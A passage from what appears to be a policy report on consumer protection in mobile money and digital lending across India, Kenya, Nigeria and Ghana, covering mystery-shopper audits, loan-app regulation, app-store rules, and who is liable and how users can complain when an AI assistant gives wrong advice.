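### Mystery shoppers and complaint records

A second Ghanaian trial changed agents' behaviour without giving customers information. It brought new agents into some localities, and misconduct, again measured by mystery shoppers, fell by half, according to IPA's *Increasing Mobile Money Competition Improves Services*.

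IPA has used the same method to check prices elsewhere. Its Transaction Cost Index covers official fees, taxes and the unofficial fees that agents add (*TCI Year 2 Comparative Report*, 2025). In Tanzania, customers withdrawing cash had a 19% chance of paying an unofficial fee (*Uncovering the True Costs of Mobile Money Services*). In Nigeria, an IPA audit found that 11% of transactions made through phone menus cost more than the central bank allows. It also found that 61% of providers made new customers buy a bank card, although opening an account is supposed to be free.

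These checks measure overcharging but do not show whether measuring it makes agents stop. A study with about 4,800 volunteer shoppers in Bangladesh and Uganda should help answer that by testing whether rating agents reduces overcharging (IPA's *Can Rating Mobile Financial Services Providers Reduce Overcharging Practices*). IPA dates the study to 2023 and lists it as in progress.

Complaints can reveal problems that no shopper thought to test for, and can sometimes stop a loss. India's system for reporting financial fraud, which began in 2021, had saved more than 111.58 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion) across 3.28 million complaints by June 2026, according to NDTV's *Centre Blocks Over 3,700 Apps To Curb Cyber Fraud* (2026). That is an average of about 34,000 rupees per complaint. These figures come from the government and exclude people who did not complain.

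Testing AI assistants with sample questions would probably uncover more mistakes than relying on complaints. A Ghanaian customer who knows the official fee can spot an overcharge, but a farmer cannot look up the right dose as easily, so n in the formula stays low. An operator or regulator could send an assistant questions in the words and languages its users use, including by voice, and have a vet or nurse check the answers. If 2% of its answers about doses were dangerous, 150 varied questions about doses would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one dangerous answer (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). Repeating the test after each update would cost little compared with sending people to hundreds of villages.

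### How India, Kenya and Nigeria regulated lending apps

Governments acted against lending apps after reports that lenders had taken borrowers' contact lists and used them to shame people into paying. India's central bank issued guidelines in September 2022 and consolidated them in May 2025, according to Saraf and Partners' *RBI Notifies the RBI (Digital Lending) Directions, 2025* (2025). The rules cover debt collection, data privacy and complaints, and bind licensed lenders, their apps and the companies they hire. The Reserve Bank of India (2025) also requires lenders to report their apps for a public directory, which opened in July 2025. Borrowers can use the directory to check whether an app works with a licensed lender, but only if they know about it and can read it.

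In early 2021, a central bank working group found more than 600 illegal loan apps in a single search. The government had blocked 87 such apps by December 2025, according to Business Today's *87 illegal loan apps banned by the government* (2025). By June 2026, it had blocked 3,718 apps, but that total includes other kinds of fraudulent app.

It is unknown whether Indian borrowers suffer less harassment than before. In March 2026, members of parliament asked how much money illegal loan apps had taken and how many cases the authorities had registered in each of the last five years. TaxGuru's *Growing Menace of Illegal Loan Apps* (2026) reproduces the government's reply, which gives neither figure on the grounds that policing is a matter for the states.

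Kenya requires digital lenders to hold a licence. The Central Bank of Kenya has received more than 800 applications since March 2022 and had licensed 252 lenders by July 2026, according to its *Licensing of Digital Credit Providers* (2026). The bank reviews a lender's business model, consumer protection and directors before granting a licence. By May 2026, licensed lenders had made 8.37 million loans averaging about 18,000 shillings ($140).

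A licence does not guarantee good behaviour. In the 2025 consumer survey, three years after licensing began, a third of Kenyan borrowers reported harassment by debt collectors. Without a comparable earlier survey, it is unclear whether that was an improvement, and the figure also covers banks and instalment plans.

In Nigeria, the Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) introduced interim registration rules for loan apps in 2022. In December 2023 it announced that it had reduced harassment and defamatory messages by 80%, but Nairametrics' *FCCPC reports 80% drop in loan app harassment* (2023) gives no data to support the figure. One reader commented that most of the banned apps had returned under new names. Less than two months later, the commission warned that violations were rising and that even registered lenders were using unethical methods (Akintaro, 2024, *FCCPC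 raises alarm as loan apps continue to violate its regulation*). Both statements could be true if harassment fell and then rose again, but the 80% figure is poor evidence of a lasting improvement.

Stronger Nigerian rules on digital lending took effect on 21 July 2025. Lenders must register, state their terms clearly and protect borrowers' data, and they must not lend automatically. Penalties include fines of up to 100 million naira or 1% of turnover, and disqualification of directors for up to five years (FCCPC's *Digital Lending* (2025)). After a deadline in January 2026, the FCCPC removed lenders that had not complied from its public register (FCCPC's *Digital Lending Rule* (2026)). BusinessDay reported at the time that 457 lenders had full approval and that more than 100 apps from unregistered companies were on a watchlist.

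Then a trade association sued. A court order in April 2026 made the commission suspend the rules for about three months, until the Federal High Court upheld them on 20 July (allAfrica, *Nigeria*, 2026). The association appealed and asked for another suspension (Agbo, *WASPAN challenges FCCPC’s digital lending powers at Court of Appeal*, 2026). Lawsuits could also delay rules on AI assistants, which can gain millions of users in the meantime.

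### App stores as regulators

Google can act faster than a court because it decides which apps its store carries. Since 31 May 2023, it has barred personal loan apps from reading contacts and photos, according to Techpoint Africa. The ban now also applies to loan calculators and wage-advance apps, and it covers precise location and the list of other apps on the phone. Under a separate policy, Google requires the developer of any other app that requests the whole contact list to explain why letting the user pick individual contacts would not be enough.

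Many lenders ignored the ban. In January 2026, Akanji and colleagues reported that 147 of the 435 loan apps they examined broke Google's policy. They also found that 141 apps approved by a country's regulator broke that country's rules. Together, the offending apps had more than 300 million downloads. Google acted only after the researchers reported their findings to it. The researchers recommend that regulators scan apps automatically before approving them and audit them regularly afterwards to catch lenders that ask for more data in later updates.

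The clearest before-and-after figures come from the Philippines, where complaints to the privacy regulator about online lenders peaked one September. In October the regulator ordered 26 lenders to shut down, with help from Google and the telecoms regulator. By November, new complaints had fallen by 90%, to 14 (National Privacy Commission's *Following NPC stop processing order on 26 online lenders, drop in complaints*). This suggests shutting down the worst lenders can help quickly. But regulators tend to act when complaints peak, so some of the fall might have happened anyway, and two months is too short to tell whether the lenders came back under other names.

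None of these figures shows how many borrowers moved from licensed lenders to illegal ones. To find out, researchers would need to survey similar groups of borrowers before and after a rule takes effect, asking which apps they used and how the lenders treated them.

### What law covers an assistant's advice?

Suppose an Indian shopkeeper asks a free voice assistant about a loan offer, and it tells him there is no late fee. He borrows and later pays 1,500 rupees (about $16) in late fees. If the lender hid the fee, he can complain about the lender under India's digital lending rules. Those rules probably do not cover the assistant unless it arranges loans for the lender. Similarly, Nigeria's rules require lenders and their partners to register together, and those partners might include an assistant that earns commission.

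Google's policy on financial apps also covers "personalized advice" about managing money and requires those apps to obey local law, according to Finextra's *Google bans personal loan apps from accessing user contacts*. The policy could apply to an assistant in Google's store but not to one that people reach by phone call or on WhatsApp.

India regulates people who give investment advice for payment. Since December 2024, registered advisers have been responsible for any advice they take from an AI tool. The rules don't cover free assistants or answers to questions about small loans.

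Whether consumer law protects a user depends partly on whether the user pays. India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 excludes free services. But in a 1995 case about hospitals, under an earlier law with the same exclusion, the Supreme Court held that patients who paid nothing could still claim if the hospital charged others. By that reasoning, users of the free version of a commercial assistant might have a claim, but users of a charity's assistant that is free to everyone might not. Kenya's Consumer Protection Act of 2012 also deals mainly with agreements for payment. Nigeria's 2018 consumer law is broader because it counts anyone who receives a service as a consumer, but it is aimed at commercial activity, so it may not cover charities.

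Data protection law covers how an assistant handles people's personal information, but rarely whether its advice is right. If an operator in Kenya or Nigeria leaks a user's messages about her pregnancy, she can claim compensation. India's 2023 data protection law provides for fines, paid to the government, but not for compensation. Most of its duties on companies were due to begin only in May 2027, under rules issued in November 2025.

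AI-specific guidance adds little that a user could enforce. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 are voluntary, and the binding rules that followed in February 2026 require labels on realistic synthetic audio and video. The labels may help against cloned voices but not against a wrong answer about a late fee. Kenya's 2025 national AI strategy sets goals for the government but imposes no duties on operators.

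### Who pays when the advice is wrong?

The shopkeeper could also sue for negligence. India, Kenya and Nigeria all inherited English common law, under which people who give careless advice may have to pay for the resulting loss. The claimant must normally show that the adviser took responsibility for the advice and that it was reasonable to rely on it. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, the 1963 English case that established this, the bank escaped liability because it had given its opinion "without responsibility". Many assistants carry similar warnings, though a court might be less willing to accept a written warning as a defence if the claimant cannot read.

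The operator is most likely to be liable, since it chooses the model, writes the standing instructions and offers the service to the public. It might then try to recover any damages it pays from the model's developer, depending on their contract. A phone company that only carries the call is less involved in the advice, although it would be more exposed to liability if it sold the assistant under its own name.

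In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave a wrong answer about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the passenger had bought a ticket and kept a screenshot of the answer, whereas the shopkeeper has paid the operator nothing and has no text from his voice call to show. The decision is also not binding in India, where 1,500 rupees would hardly pay for a lawyer.

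First-time and low-literacy users need a cheap way to complain in their own language. India's National Consumer Helpline takes calls in 17 languages and passes complaints to companies, but it cannot order them to pay. The national cybercrime helpline, 1930, would cover a fake loan app but not an unintended error by an assistant.

In Kenya, people can complain to the data protection commissioner orally, and the office must write the complaint down. This suits people who cannot write, but the commissioner handles only complaints about personal data. Kenya's central bank gives an email address for reports about unlicensed lenders. Nigeria's FCCPC also directs complaints about lenders to an email address, although it has phone lines.

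Letting users complain through the assistant itself could work better. A user could say "this advice was wrong" in the same language and through the same channel as the original question, and a staff member could then call back. The operator would need to save the answer with the complaint so that the user does not have to prove what the assistant said. An independent body would still have to hear complaints that the operator rejects.

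### Would strict rules take free assistants away?

A charity that pays for a free assistant may close it if one wrong answer could lead to an expensive lawsuit. A large company might instead block all questions about health and money in countries where it earns little. Better-off people could still see a doctor or pay for another service, so novice users would lose the most.

Experience with digital credit partly supports this objection. Usim (2026) reports in *Instant loans shrink as new FCCPC rules tighten lending* that instant loans have become harder to get in Nigeria because lenders must now check whether borrowers can repay. The article gives no figures, and some people whom lenders turn away may be better off without the loan. Nigeria's regulator also found that more borrowers defaulted after harassment declined, and worried that lenders might collapse (Lagos Mag's *Loan Apps*). The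 regulator's head at the time told reporters that letting businesses die would be a failure of consumer protection.

The Ghanaian trial shows that protecting customers can also increase use, because people do more business with agents they trust. It does not show that heavy legal duties on AI providers would have the same effect. The researchers paid for the programme, and agents only had to charge the official fee, which they already knew. Making an assistant accurate is harder, and telling its operator that users may complain is not enough to achieve it.

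A rule requiring home visits to every user would cost far more than running most free assistants. J-PAL puts the cost of the Ghanaian programme at about $4 per person, mainly for a service that people use repeatedly. At the 2024 price that Björkegren and colleagues calculated for Sierra Leone, $4 would pay for about 13,000 AI answers. Test questions, saved answers and a complaint option inside the assistant would be much cheaper than home visits, and most of the work does not increase with each new user.

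Requiring operators to test for dangerous mistakes, correct them and tell the people who received them is easier to defend than making operators pay for every wrong answer, which would probably drive out many free services. Operators that failed to meet these duties would owe compensation. The requirements could increase with the number of users and the danger of the subject. A pilot service that advises on planting dates might need only a named contact and a record of its answers, while a national service that gives medicine doses would need independent tests before its launch and after every major update.
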